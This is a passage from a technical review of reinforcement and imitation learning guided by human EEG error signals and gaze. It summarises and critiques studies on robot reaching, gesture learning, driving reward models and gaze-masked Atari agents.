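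The argument also depends on the decoder's errors being independent, which is doubtful. Xu and colleagues found that some mistakes in their maze game were easier to detect than others. Suppose the decoder wrongly flags 26% of correct actions as mistakes but detects only 25% of one inconspicuous kind of mistake. The gap for that kind is −0.01, so the agent will learn nothing useful about it however often the person watches, though the decoder's overall accuracy may look fine.

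### False alarms late in learning

As the agent improves, a growing share of the decoder's alarms are false. Take a decoder with $s = c = 0.75$. While half of the agent's moves are wrong, three quarters of the alarms are real. Once only 10% of the moves are wrong, 100 moves contain 10 mistakes and 90 correct moves. On average, the decoder flags 7.5 of the mistakes and 22.5 of the correct moves, so the share of real alarms is

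$$\frac{0.1\times 0.75}{0.1\times 0.75+0.9\times 0.25} = 0.25$$

A robot that undid every flagged move would reverse three good moves for each bad one.

Q-learning works better because it compares how often different actions set off an alarm. A correct move sets one off 25% of the time and a wrong move 75% of the time, however rare mistakes have become. But a high learning rate can make the agent react too strongly to a single label. With rewards of +1 and −1, and ignoring later rewards, the value of a correct move settles around 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one false alarm lowers it to 0.35. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would fall to −0.25, and the agent would start to prefer moves it had never tried.

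An engineer could instead raise the threshold for an alarm, but the decoder would then miss more mistakes. Suppose its scores for mistakes and for correct actions follow bell curves of equal width. If the engineer raises the threshold until the decoder labels 95% of correct moves as correct, it will detect only 38% of the mistakes. Nearly half of the alarms would now be real, but the reward gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.33. This would help a robot that undoes flagged moves but probably hurt an agent that learns from averages.

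False alarms can still slow the last stage of learning. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, if the grader never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. They derived these rates for an algorithm that rescales rewards within each batch of answers, so we can't assume the rates hold for Q-learning.

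### Reaching for targets with a cursor and a robot arm

Iturrate and colleagues tested the method on 12 able-bodied volunteers with three devices, each on a different day. The first was a cursor on a line of nine squares. The second was a simulated robot arm that could point at 13 positions and move up, down, left or right between them. The third was a real robot arm two metres from the volunteer. It made the same movements on a transparent panel between them, where neighbouring positions were 15 centimetres apart.

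In the calibration session, each person watched about 350 movements, and at first 20% of them were wrong. The session took 25 minutes on average and at most 45. The decoder used linear discriminant analysis on signals from eight of the 16 electrodes. During the learning that followed, only the person knew the target. The agent started each run with an empty table, and the device made 100 moves per run. Each time the device reached the target, the software moved it to another position.

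| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Directions of movement | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoder accuracy while the device learned | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Targets reached per 100 moves, random device | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Targets reached per 100 moves, calibration targets | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Targets reached per 100 moves, new targets | Not tested | 14.4 | 12.5 |

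The devices reached about five times as many targets as they would have by moving at random. Results varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 targets, and for one person the decoder was no better than chance with the simulated arm. By the end of a run, the cursor needed about 1.2 times as many moves as the shortest path. This was about as good as possible, because a fifth of its moves were still random, and even a cursor that had learned every correct move would have needed about 1.25 times the shortest path. The two arms took about twice the shortest path to the calibration targets, so they could still improve.

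During calibration with the arms, the target was always at the top or the bottom. In the test it could also be on the far left or right, and the same decoder worked about equally well. This suggests that the decoder was responding to whether a move was correct and not to its direction, which also makes eye movements an unlikely explanation. But the agent had to learn each target from scratch, which took 100 moves, or about five and a half minutes with an arm.

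Decoder accuracy stayed roughly level through each run, even as mistakes became rarer. This is encouraging because the brain's response to errors depends partly on how often they happen. But accuracy here is the share of all moves that the decoder labelled correctly, and most moves late in a run are correct, so it is weaker evidence of how well the decoder detected mistakes.

Iturrate Gil's doctoral thesis, *Robot learning and control using error-related cognitive brain signals* (2014), gives more detail on the same experiments. The cursor learned the right move for 94% of the positions it had visited, the simulated arm for 85% and the real arm for 87%. People with more accurate decoders taught the arms more of the right moves (a correlation of about 0.75), but for the cursor the correlation was only 0.13. The number of labels per move could explain this difference. The cursor has at most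 18 combinations of position and move, so 100 moves provide at least five labels for each on average. The arms have up to 52 combinations and may get only two labels for each, so the decoder's errors are less likely to average out.

### Learning what a gesture means

In the reaching tasks, one move leads to the next. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, used a task without such sequences. A person makes a hand gesture, the robot moves left, right or forward, and the person sees whether the movement was the intended one. The robot has to learn which gesture goes with which movement. This is a contextual bandit, a form of reinforcement learning in which decisions don't affect later situations, so only the immediate reward counts.

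A sensor described each gesture with four numbers: three for the direction of the palm and one for how tightly the hand was closed. For each movement $a$, the algorithm fitted weights $\hat\theta_a$ that predict the reward from these numbers, $x$. It then chose the movement with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + b_a$$

where $b_a$ is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the algorithm has little experience of that movement with similar gestures. The bonus makes the robot try things out early on and matters less as the data accumulate.

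Seven people worked with a simulated robot and seven with a real one, including two who worked with both. To calibrate the decoder, they first watched preprogrammed movements, 11% of them wrong, without making any gestures. In the test, the decoder's balanced accuracy averaged 91% with the simulated robot and 90% with the real one. The simulated robot made an average of 9.6 wrong movements out of 90, and the real one 4.9 out of 60. A robot choosing at random would have made about 60 and 40 wrong movements, respectively. Only the simulation test was long enough to compare its two halves, and wrong movements were significantly rarer in the second half.

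These results are less impressive than they look, because Kim and colleagues trained the algorithm before each test. They used another person's gestures, three times for each kind, with simulated feedback that was always right. This is a considerable head start when there are only three gestures to learn. They also tested one person without this training and report that learning was stable, but a single person is weak evidence.

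The other problem is that the real robot made only four to seven wrong movements per person. The decoder detected all of them for five of the seven people and missed three for each of the other two. Balanced accuracy gives these few mistakes the same weight as more than fifty correct movements, so one more missed mistake could have lowered a person's score by about 7 to 12 percentage points.

To make missed mistakes less likely, the researchers had the decoder label each response twice, using two overlapping time windows. The robot received a reward of 1 if both labels were "no error" and 0 otherwise. If the two labels were independent, and the decoder were right 75% of the time on both mistakes and correct movements, this rule would detect 94% of the mistakes but label only 56% of correct movements as correct. Correct movements would earn 0.5 more reward on average than wrong ones, the same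 as with a single label. But there would be fewer missed mistakes and more false alarms, and a missed mistake does more harm to this algorithm because it rewards the wrong movement. In the real-robot test, the robot made more wrong movements for people whose mistakes the decoder missed more often (a correlation of −0.90 between sensitivity and wrong movements), but that correlation depends almost entirely on the two people with missed mistakes.

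### Steering a cursor without knowing it

People in these experiments knew that the machine was learning from them. *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (Zander, Krol and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they need to know. Nineteen people watched a cursor jump between the points of a 4 × 4 grid, in up to eight directions, with one corner marked as the target. For each person, a decoder learned from 600 random jumps to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135 degrees off course. Sixteen of them then continued to a stage in which, without their knowledge, each jump the decoder labelled as correct made the cursor more likely to move in that direction again.

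| Jumps needed to reach the target | 4 × 4 grid | 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random cursor | 27 | 90 |
| Cursor guided by EEG | 13 | 23 |
| Cursor with perfect labels (simulated) | 10 | 14 |

On the small grid, the EEG closed 82% of the gap between a random cursor and one trained with perfect labels. On the larger grid, which the researchers hadn't used for calibration, it closed 88%. The larger grid was not much harder to learn because the cursor learned only how likely it should be to move in each of the eight directions, whereas Iturrate's devices learned a separate move for each position. This is enough when the target is in a corner, but it would fail if the cursor had to go round an obstacle.

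The brain's response carried more information than the system used to control the cursor. The size of the response about 180 milliseconds after a jump changed steadily with the angle between the jump and the direction of the target. The decoder's output also changed steadily with this angle, even though the decoder was trained only on jumps at the two extremes. A system that used these differences as a graded reward might have needed fewer jumps.

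The participants didn't know they were steering the cursor, so their reactions were strictly implicit feedback. But Zander and colleagues asked them to judge whether every jump was acceptable and press one of two keys to answer. The system recorded the key presses but didn't use them for steering. This task kept people's attention on the judgement that the decoder was meant to detect. Someone half-watching a robot might not produce such a clear response. In this experiment, the key presses could also have supplied the same yes-or-no judgement without electrodes.

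Steering without awareness also raises a problem of consent. The paper warns that such a system can choose what to show people in order to learn from their automatic reactions, and argues that users should always have access to full information about its goals and actions.

### Why the tasks stay small

When the decoder's label is the only reward, a person has to watch every step of learning. The arms in the reaching experiment moved about once every three seconds, which gives roughly 1,100 labels an hour. At that rate, someone would have to watch for 135 hours, without taking a break or losing interest, to label the 150,000 steps for which Kim, Shin and Lee trained their can-carrying agents. Speeding up the arm doesn't solve this, because the decoders in these experiments use 0.4 to 0.7 seconds of EEG for each label. At ten moves a second, the responses to successive moves would overlap.

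Learning time also grows exponentially with the size of the task, as Iturrate Gil notes. The robot arm in his experiments has seven joints. If each joint could take just ten positions, the arm would have ten million states, and a table would need an entry for every movement in each of them. The experiment avoided this because the arm's controller could already move the hand from one of the 13 points to the next, so the agent only had to learn which point to go to. A neural network could replace the table and apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, but such networks usually need many examples too.

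It is also unclear whether watching the agent is effortless. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list the lack of extra mental workload as an advantage of using error responses as a reward. Iturrate and colleagues had nine other people rate the workload of their three tasks on a standard 0–100 questionnaire. The averages were 28 for the cursor, 42 for the simulated arm and 47 for the real one. The study didn't compare these ratings with those of people who pressed a button instead, so they don't show how much effort, if any, the EEG saves.

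An agent needs fewer labels if it has less to learn. If an engineer computes the best way to reach each possible target in advance, as in Iturrate's self-calibrating cursor system, the labels only have to show which target the person has in mind. Each label is then evidence for or against many targets at once. If the decoder is right 74% of the time, a "no error" label multiplies the odds of a target for which the move was right, relative to one for which it was wrong, by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Iturrate Gil reports that this approach cut learning time from tens of minutes to as little as half a minute. But the robot must already be able to reach every target, so the person is selecting one of its existing skills rather than teaching it a new one.

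## Adding brain feedback to a task's own reward

Brain labels help an agent from its first move, when it would learn little from a sparse reward, but unlike the reward they require someone to keep watching. Later researchers therefore combined the two. In the designs that need the least human time, a person watches for less than an hour, software fits a model to the decoded labels, and the agent then trains with that model and the sparse reward, without the person.

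### Brain labels as a guide to exploration

Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, taught a simulated wheeled robot to cross an 11 by 12 metre area without hitting obstacles. At each step, the robot can drive forward 30 centimetres or turn 30 degrees left or right. It chooses based on 13 numbers: ten distances from a laser scanner, two for the goal's position and one for the robot's heading. The reward is +100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other step. The best route takes 17 to 19 steps, so a robot that acts at random will hardly ever reach the goal.

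Training has three stages. In the first, a person watches the robot act at random, once every 1.5 seconds, for about 600 actions. A route-planning algorithm works out the best action at each step, and any other action counts as a mistake. These examples train an EEGNet decoder for that person.

In the second stage, the person watches the robot attempt the task for 25 minutes, which is long enough for about 1,000 labels. A small neural network, $\hat F$, learns to predict whether the decoder will output "no error" for a given action in a given state. The robot always takes the action with the best prediction:

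$$\pi_{HF}(s)=\arg\max_a \hat F(s,a)$$

Akinola and colleagues call this the human-feedback policy. The network keeps learning while the robot drives, and it trains on the stored labels many times because there are so few. It has only 16 hidden units, which limits how closely it can fit the noise.

In the third stage, the robot trains without a person, using ordinary reinforcement learning on the sparse reward. At the start of each attempt, the software gives control to the human-feedback policy with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise to the policy that the robot is learning. The value of $\epsilon$ starts at 0.8 and falls linearly to zero halfway through training, so the human-feedback policy controls about a fifth of all attempts. The human-feedback policy only has to reach the goal often enough for the robot to discover the reward there.

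In this design, the brain labels influence which situations the robot experiences but aren't part of the reward. The robot learns its final behavior from the sparse reward, so a wrong label can waste some attempts but can't teach the robot that collisions are good.

To find out how accurate the labels must be, Akinola and colleagues first replaced the person with an "oracle", a program that had access to the best action and gave the right label 55%, 60% or 70% of the time. They ran each version ten times. At 60% or 70%, the robot learned about as well as with a hand-made rich reward, which also took off points for being far from the goal or facing away from it. At 55%, it did not learn as well, and with the sparse reward alone it failed to learn the task. Labels that are right only 60% of the time can be enough because the network pools them across similar positions.

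Seven people then took part with real EEG, in sessions of about 55 minutes that included practice and a short test of the decoder. The labels produced a policy that helped the robot learn for the five people whose decoders were right 60% to 67% of the time, but not for the other two, whose decoders were right 56% and 57% of the time.

This fits the oracle tests surprisingly well, given how imprecisely decoder accuracy was measured. The decoder test lasted five minutes, or about 200 actions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A decoder measured at 57% may be no worse than one measured at 60%. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a decoder is useful. With three actions to choose from, a random robot is wrong about two thirds of the time, so a decoder that always output "error" would score about 67%. The success of five of the policies is better evidence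 that their decoders had picked up something useful.

The task was also narrow. The goal never moved, and the robot always started within the same 20-by-20-centimetre square, so it essentially learned one route. Akinola and colleagues kept the goal fixed because they thought 1,000 noisy labels were too few to learn a policy for many goals.

### A model of the watcher as an extra reward

The most direct way to add brain feedback to a task's own reward is to subtract a penalty whenever the decoder detects an error. Xu and colleagues tried this in their Maze game, and the agent learned faster. But each training run needed about 2,070 labels, which took about 52 minutes of watching at one move every 1.5 seconds. Their alternative is to collect the labels before training starts and use them to build a permanent replacement for the person watching.

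A search program first plays the game. It favors moves that have led to wins, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, so its games are reasonably good but varied. People watch the first 10 or 20 of these games while the decoder labels every move. Watching 20 games took about 13 minutes and produced an average of 506 labels per person, 75.56% fewer than with a penalty at every step.

The next step is to fit a model of the person. Xu and colleagues assume that the person attaches a value $Q_h(s,a)$ to each move and would choose better moves more often:

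$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_h(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_h(s,b)/\tau}}$$

This is a "soft-Q" policy, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the person favours the best move. If $\tau$ is 1 and the only two possible moves have values of 2 and 0, the person would choose the better one 88% of the time. The software adjusts $Q_h$ until moves labelled "no error" have high probabilities and moves labelled "error" have low ones. Because the probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, the model can treat an odd label as a lapse. However, the probabilities in each position must add up to 1, so two equally good moves can each get at most one half, and the model cannot represent a person who is fully content with both.

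The software then works backwards from these values to a reward. If the agent moves from position $s$ to position $s'$, the auxiliary reward is

$$r_a(s,a)=Q_h(s,a)+t(s)-\gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q_h(s',a')+t(s')\right]$$

where $t$ is a correction that depends only on the position. The formula is easier to understand over a whole game, because most of the terms cancel. If the value at the end of the game is zero, what remains is

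$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_a(s_k,a_k)=C-\sum_k \gamma^k\left[\max_b Q_h(s_k,b)-Q_h(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

where $C$ depends only on the starting position. At each move, the agent loses as much auxiliary reward as the modelled person would have gained by moving differently. The correction $t$ survives only in $C$, so it has no effect on which behaviour is best. Its purpose is to keep the rewards for single moves small and steady in places where labels are scarce. The software fits it to the labelled games and to additional random moves that need no labels.

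Finally, the agent receives the game's own reward plus $\beta r_a$, with a weight that falls as it plays more games:

$$\beta(e)=3e^{-e/80}$$

Here $e$ is the number of games played so far. The weight falls from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. The model of the person will be wrong in some positions, and if the weight were fixed, these mistakes could permanently change what counts as good play. Because the weight falls, the game's own reward eventually mostly determines what the agent learns.

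Xu and colleagues tested the method with labels from five people, training each agent until it had won 32 games in a row. They report that the labels made learning 2.25 times faster than with the sparse reward alone. The agents also learned faster than those that received a penalty at every step, with only a quarter as many labels. In further tests with two people's labels, learning was slower when the researchers removed $t$, kept the weight constant, or replaced the soft-Q model with a plain neural network trained to predict the labels.

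The figure of 2.25 counts only the games the agent plays, not the watching, the calibration or the search program's games. The search program also learned from its wins and losses, and the agent without brain labels had no access to those games. A fairer comparison would give both agents the same 20 games but only one of them the labels. Still, the plain network helped less when the labels were less accurate, which suggests that the labels themselves helped.

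The software must have reused recorded responses, because nobody can have watched all of these runs live. Each person spent less than 15 minutes on each game, while the agents that needed a label at every step used about 2,070 labels per run, and the results average ten runs. Reuse is reasonable in a maze of 100 squares with four possible moves, because the agent often repeats the same move in the same square and the software can use a response recorded for that move. A matching recording is much harder to find for a robot arm that moves continuously.

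### The error probability as a continuous reward

In the can study, Kim and colleagues fed the decoder's output into the reward without fitting a model in between. The decoder gives each stretch of EEG a probability of error, $p_t$, and the brain reward is

$$r_t^{\text{EEG}}=1-p_t$$

The agent receives this probability, multiplied by a weight, in addition to the sparse reward. The advantage of a probability over a yes-or-no label is that an uncertain decoder changes the reward less than a confident one. The decoder for each of the twelve people was trained only on data from the other eleven, so in principle a new user would need no calibration.

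The table gives the agents' average test results. The last two rows cover the last third of training. Path efficiency is the length of the ideal path divided by the length of the actual one. Path deviation measures how far the arm strayed from the ideal path, so lower is better.

| | Sparse reward | Sparse reward and EEG | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, first third | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
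| Success rate, second third | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, last third | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Path efficiency | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Path deviation | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Kim and colleagues describe the agents with EEG as comparable to those with the dense reward, which is a little generous for 0.39 against 0.54, although results varied widely between runs. The improvement over the sparse reward is large, and the task is much harder than a grid or a single route across a room. This would be the most impressive result in the field if a person's brain responses had produced the improvement.

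But the software replayed EEG recordings from people watching a different robot, so what the result means depends on how the software chose a recording for each movement of the simulated arm.

### The replay problem

Kim and colleagues write that a buffer fed "time-aligned epochs" (stretches of EEG, each cut out around one event) to the decoder. This could mean that each epoch was aligned with its event in the original recording or with the simulated arm. Kim's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), describes the procedure in the same words. In the follow-up study with 250,000 training steps, Kim and colleagues write that the epochs were "streamed sequentially". None of the three texts gives a rule for choosing a recording based on what the arm had just done.

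Suppose the recordings simply came one after another. The error probability would then have nothing to do with the arm's movement, and the brain reward would have the same average, $\bar r$, for every action. With a weight $w$ and attempts of $T$ steps, the expected return of any policy $\pi$ would be

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G^{\text{task}}]+w\,\bar r\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k$$

The last term is the same whether the arm knocks over the green bottle or goes around it. The agent would receive random numbers unrelated to the task.

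The agents with EEG nevertheless did much better than those without. The software may have matched recordings to movements using a rule that the papers omit, or the extra reward may have helped for reasons unrelated to the brain. Since $1-p_t$ is never negative, it adds a bonus at every step, which can change how an agent explores even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Random rewards can also make an agent try more varied movements.

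In the follow-up, the brain reward was $0.5-p_t$, which is positive when the decoded probability of an error is below 0.5 and negative when it is above. The success rate was 22% with the sparse reward alone. With the EEG reward added, it was 33%, 30%, 37%, 26% and 14% at weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop at high weights to amplified noise, which is plausible. In the earlier study, however, the highest weight they tried, 0.7, did best. The two experiments used different reward formulas and training times, so their best weights could differ, but the results still don't clearly show that the EEG signal was useful.

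The researchers could test whether the content of the EEG matters by training the agents again with the same recordings in shuffled order. If the success rate stayed at 39%, the content could not be the cause, and if it fell to zero, the recordings must have been matched to the movements in some way. None of the three texts reports such a test.

A replay that properly matched recordings to the agent's movements would answer a narrower question, which is whether a learning algorithm can cope with a real decoder's mistakes. For example, the simulator could check whether the gripper has moved towards the bottle. If it has, the software would draw a recording made after a real robot error, and otherwise one made after a correct movement. The decoder's mistakes would then include the differences between people, which a simulated oracle with a fixed accuracy leaves out. But the programmer's rule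 would still determine which movements counted as errors, so the agent would in effect be learning from a dense reward with decoder noise added.

Recordings replayed from another task can't show what people think of this arm, whether they would notice small detours, or whether their responses would still be clear after an hour. Kim and colleagues say the agents trained with EEG took longer paths because they followed people's preference for keeping clear of obstacles. The recordings can't support this explanation, because the people in them never saw the obstacles.

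The length of training is another difficulty. Each EEG window lasted two seconds, so recording a separate window for each of the 150,000 training steps would take 83 hours. If the agent received feedback at every step, the software must have reused the same windows repeatedly. A live watcher would produce a new response each time and would also get tired.

### Recordings stored with the action they belong to

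A recording can be reused more safely if it includes the state and action that the person was responding to. In 2025, Santaniello and colleagues released such a data set, which pairs fNIRS recordings with every step the agent took. In the 2026 study, they used it to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and put it in a given place. The data came from 21 people, who either watched the arm or steered it. When they watched, the arm made good and poor movements about equally often.

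The robot starts learning on its own. At a chosen point, the software adds the recorded steps to the robot's stored experience, and the robot then resumes learning from its own attempts. The recorded steps can be added because the learning algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, most often from those whose outcomes it predicted badly. Santaniello and colleagues used the decoder's output to change how often the robot learns from a step, the reward for that step, or the target for its Q-value. They compared these three methods and a fourth that combined them.

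The comparison agent received the same recorded steps without the brain signal. This is a good control because the recordings include demonstrations that could help a robot on their own. Changing the Q-value helped most, changing how often the robot revisited each step helped a little, and changing the reward made almost no difference. Making all three changes worked about as well as changing the Q-value alone. The researchers think the Q-value change helped most because the Q-value most directly determines what the robot does. The weak effect of changing the reward raises doubts about the other designs, most of which put the brain signal there, but the result comes from one algorithm and five runs per condition.

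The signal helped most when the recorded steps came at the very beginning of training. Once the robot's success rate had passed 20%, the signal no longer improved learning. Human feedback is most useful before the agent has found the task's own reward, which is also why the two earlier designs use falling weights.

Santaniello and colleagues also flipped a growing share of the decoder's outputs at random, and the gains shrank towards the level of the comparison agent. So the decoder's output was useful to the robot, but it is less certain that the useful information came from the brain. The researchers trained the decoders on all the available participant data, apparently including the recordings that later guided the robot. A decoder could then partly repeat memorised labels, which came from comparing each action with a near-optimal policy. This is a serious concern because the group's earlier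 decoders failed on new people. Training the decoder on some people and guiding the robot with recordings from others would resolve it.

### Penalising situations that alarm drivers

Researchers can also train a model to predict brain responses from what a person sees, and then apply it to scenes that nobody has watched. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this for driving in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*. People wearing EEG caps drove in a virtual-reality simulator behind a car that braked without warning every few seconds. The analysis covers 20 people. The researchers excluded another 12 who felt motion sick or weren't engaged enough.

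The signal is the P3, a positive wave that appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected or important event. It isn't a response to a machine's mistake, since the people were doing the driving. It was larger when drivers had to brake than when a computer braked for them, which fits the view that it reflects the effort devoted to an event.

Zhuang and colleagues divided the braking events into those with strong and weak responses. They then trained a small neural network to tell the two apart from simplified images of the scene, in which each pixel shows only what kind of object it belongs to. The network was right 82% of the time. During reinforcement learning, its estimate $\hat y$ of the probability of a strong response becomes a penalty:

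$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}-\hat y(s_t)$$

The task reward includes −100 for a collision, −1 for standing still and a bonus for keeping a suitable distance. The self-driving agent can train for a million steps without further EEG. The table shows driving scores out of 100, which combine the distance covered with a deduction for collisions. The researchers trained and tested the agents in different simulated towns.

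| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, task reward only | 16 | 45 |
| Behaviour cloning from human driving | 55 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning with human comparisons | 66 | 49 |
| Reinforcement learning with predicted brain responses | 79 | 57 |

For the human comparisons, three people chose the better of two short clips 2,000 times, which took about ten hours. The agents with predicted brain responses scored higher than those trained on these choices, but their 13-point lead in the braking task could easily be chance, because each method had only five runs and the scores had standard deviations of 31 and 39. Their 63-point improvement over the task reward alone in that task is too large to be explained by chance.

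The brain data's contribution is less clear. Drivers presumably respond strongly when the car in front is close and they have to act quickly, so an agent that avoids such scenes will keep its distance. A network might learn the same thing from when drivers braked, without any EEG. Zhuang and colleagues don't compare their network with one trained on braking or on shuffled EEG labels. Either comparison would help separate the value of the brain signal from the value of a sensible hazard warning.

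The penalty also has a different meaning from the ones in the robot studies. A strong P3 can accompany an excellent reaction, so it is weak evidence of how good the driving was. The agent learns to avoid situations that demand a lot of a driver, which is reasonable on the road but would be a poor goal for a surgical robot, for example. An agent trained on the penalty alone could do well by never moving the car, so it also needs the task's own reward. The network works only for the kind of scene on which the researchers trained it.

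### A live comparison with ratings

In *Neuroadaptive haptics*, Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a person in the loop and compared brain feedback with explicit feedback in the same task. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and a vibrating glove, and moved virtual objects to a target. An object changed colour when grasped, and the four settings added either nothing more, a sound, a vibration or both. The agent had to find out which setting felt most consistent with the real world. It had no task reward, so it depended entirely on the person's feedback.

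In one condition, people rated each grasp with a slider. In the other, a decoder used the EEG recorded after each grasp to estimate whether the sensation had matched the person's expectations. Each person had first rated 140 grasps to train the decoder, which was right about 70% of the time. The agent stopped when it had chosen the same setting five times in a row. The correct setting was the one with the highest average rating in the first session.

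Of the eight people in this analysis, the agent found the right setting for three with the slider and for two with the EEG. An agent that picked one of the four settings at random would be right for two people on average, so neither kind of feedback clearly worked, and we can't conclude from this study whether EEG is worse than ratings. Gehrke and colleagues blame noisy feedback and the small number of grasps, usually 25 to 30 before the agent stopped. People's ratings of the colour change alone and of vibration also became more positive over time. The differences between settings were small, and only vibration and sound differed significantly in the first session, so for some people there may have been no clear right setting.

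The agent's learning schedule probably contributed too. Its choices are all random at first, and both the share of random choices and the learning rate fall after each grasp. If the software applies the published formulas to the previous value each time, both reach their minimum after about 21 grasps. From then on, the agent hardly learns anything and nearly always picks the setting it currently rates highest. Five identical choices after that bring the total to about 26, close to when many runs stopped. The agent would then have based its decision on about five rewards per setting. This would also explain why the agent took the same number of grasps on average with ratings as with EEG, since the schedule ended the learning in both cases.

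## Using a demonstrator's gaze to train an imitating agent

Brain responses help an agent judge its own actions. When a person demonstrates the task, the actions are already good, and the agent has to work out what they were a response to. Behaviour cloning ignores this question. It fits a policy $\pi_\theta$ to pairs of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$ by minimising

$$L_{BC}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$$

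Any part of the image that helps to predict the action lowers this loss, including parts that the person never considered.

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from video filmed inside the cab. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and it is much easier to recognise than a distant traffic light, so the network may learn to brake when the indicator is on. When the network drives, the indicator stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts to brake. This fault, called causal confusion, occurs when an agent relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of the reason for that action. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because the indicator lights up in those too.

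To measure the harm from copying previous actions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, a standard test in this field, with the player's previous action displayed on the screen. Players often repeat an action for many frames, so a network can predict most actions by copying the display. Compared with the normal games, behaviour cloning's scores fell by 64% in Demon Attack and 58% in Q*bert, but by only 1% in Freeway.

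A driver looks at the traffic light and not at the indicator, so a record of the driver's gaze could help the network learn which of the two matters. But gaze can help only if the misleading cue appears in the image. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a driving policy that also receives the car's speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Gaze data can't correct this error, because the speed isn't in the image. The paper calls this kind of error, known as causal confusion, a standing hazard of imitation learning, because researchers have needed a separate fix for almost every form of it.

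### From eye movements to a gaze map

An eye tracker delivers a list of points, while a network works with images. The usual way to connect them is to blur every point into a small round patch and add the patches up:

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-f_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ are the positions where the person looked, and $Z$ makes the map add up to 1. The width $\sigma$ is usually one degree of visual angle, which is about the width of a finger at arm's length and roughly the size of the area that people see sharply. Most Atari agents receive the screen as an 84 by 84 pixel image, on which one degree covers only two or three pixels, so the tracker has to be accurate.

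*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) supplied most of the data for this work. It contains 117 hours of play by four amateurs in 20 games, with eight million actions and 328 million gaze samples. The average tracking error at the end of a session was 0.4 degrees. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key or held one down. People take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at the normal 60 frames a second, the recording would pair each action with an image about 17 frames after the one that prompted it. Pausing avoids this and gives players time to look at everything that matters. It also makes the recordings unusually clean, but *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Bera, Goecks and colleagues, 2021) points out that a drone can't be paused in flight.

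Some methods need a gaze map while the agent is acting, when no person is looking at the screen. They use a gaze predictor, a network trained to produce the map from the image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, trained one for each of eight games, using recordings of three players. Its input is the last four frames and the motion between frames, and its loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real map $G$ and the predicted map $\hat G$:

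$$D_{KL}(G\,\Vert\,\hat G)=\sum_x G(x)\log\frac{G(x)}{\hat G(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the maps are identical and becomes large if the predictor gives a low probability to a place where the person looked.

In every game, the predictors distinguished the places where the player looked from the rest of the screen with an AUC above 0.93. This somewhat overstates their accuracy, because much of an Atari screen is obviously irrelevant. The correlation between the predicted and real gaze maps was between 0.44 and 0.71. Simple image features did far worse, because players look at what they need, which is often not what stands out. A classic saliency model, which marks places that stand out in brightness or orientation, had AUCs between 0.35 and 0.69, and a map of everything that moved had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.78.

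Fifteen minutes of recordings were enough to train a gaze predictor to an AUC above 0.94 in seven of the eight games. Gaze differs between players, though, and when Zhang and colleagues tested a predictor on a player whose data it hadn't been trained on, the average correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.39.

### Gaze as an input

AGIL, short for attention-guided imitation learning, multiplies the image by the predicted gaze map, so that only the places where a player would probably look stay bright. The policy network has two pathways, one for the full image $I$ and one for the masked image, and averages their outputs:

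$$h=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[f_1(I)+f_2(I\odot\hat G)\right]$$

The last layer predicts the action from $h$. The network includes the first pathway because a player can act on something seen a moment earlier, which the mask would hide. When it plays, AGIL needs the gaze predictor but not an eye tracker.

The mask raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 46% to 62% in Seaquest and from 55% to 71% in Ms. Pac-Man, but made no difference to prediction accuracy in Freeway and River Raid. Game scores rose in all eight games, with a median gain of about 51%. The gains ranged from 3% in Freeway, where the agents were already close to the maximum, to 1,144% in Breakout. The Breakout score still rose only from 1.6 to 19.9, far below the best human score of 508.

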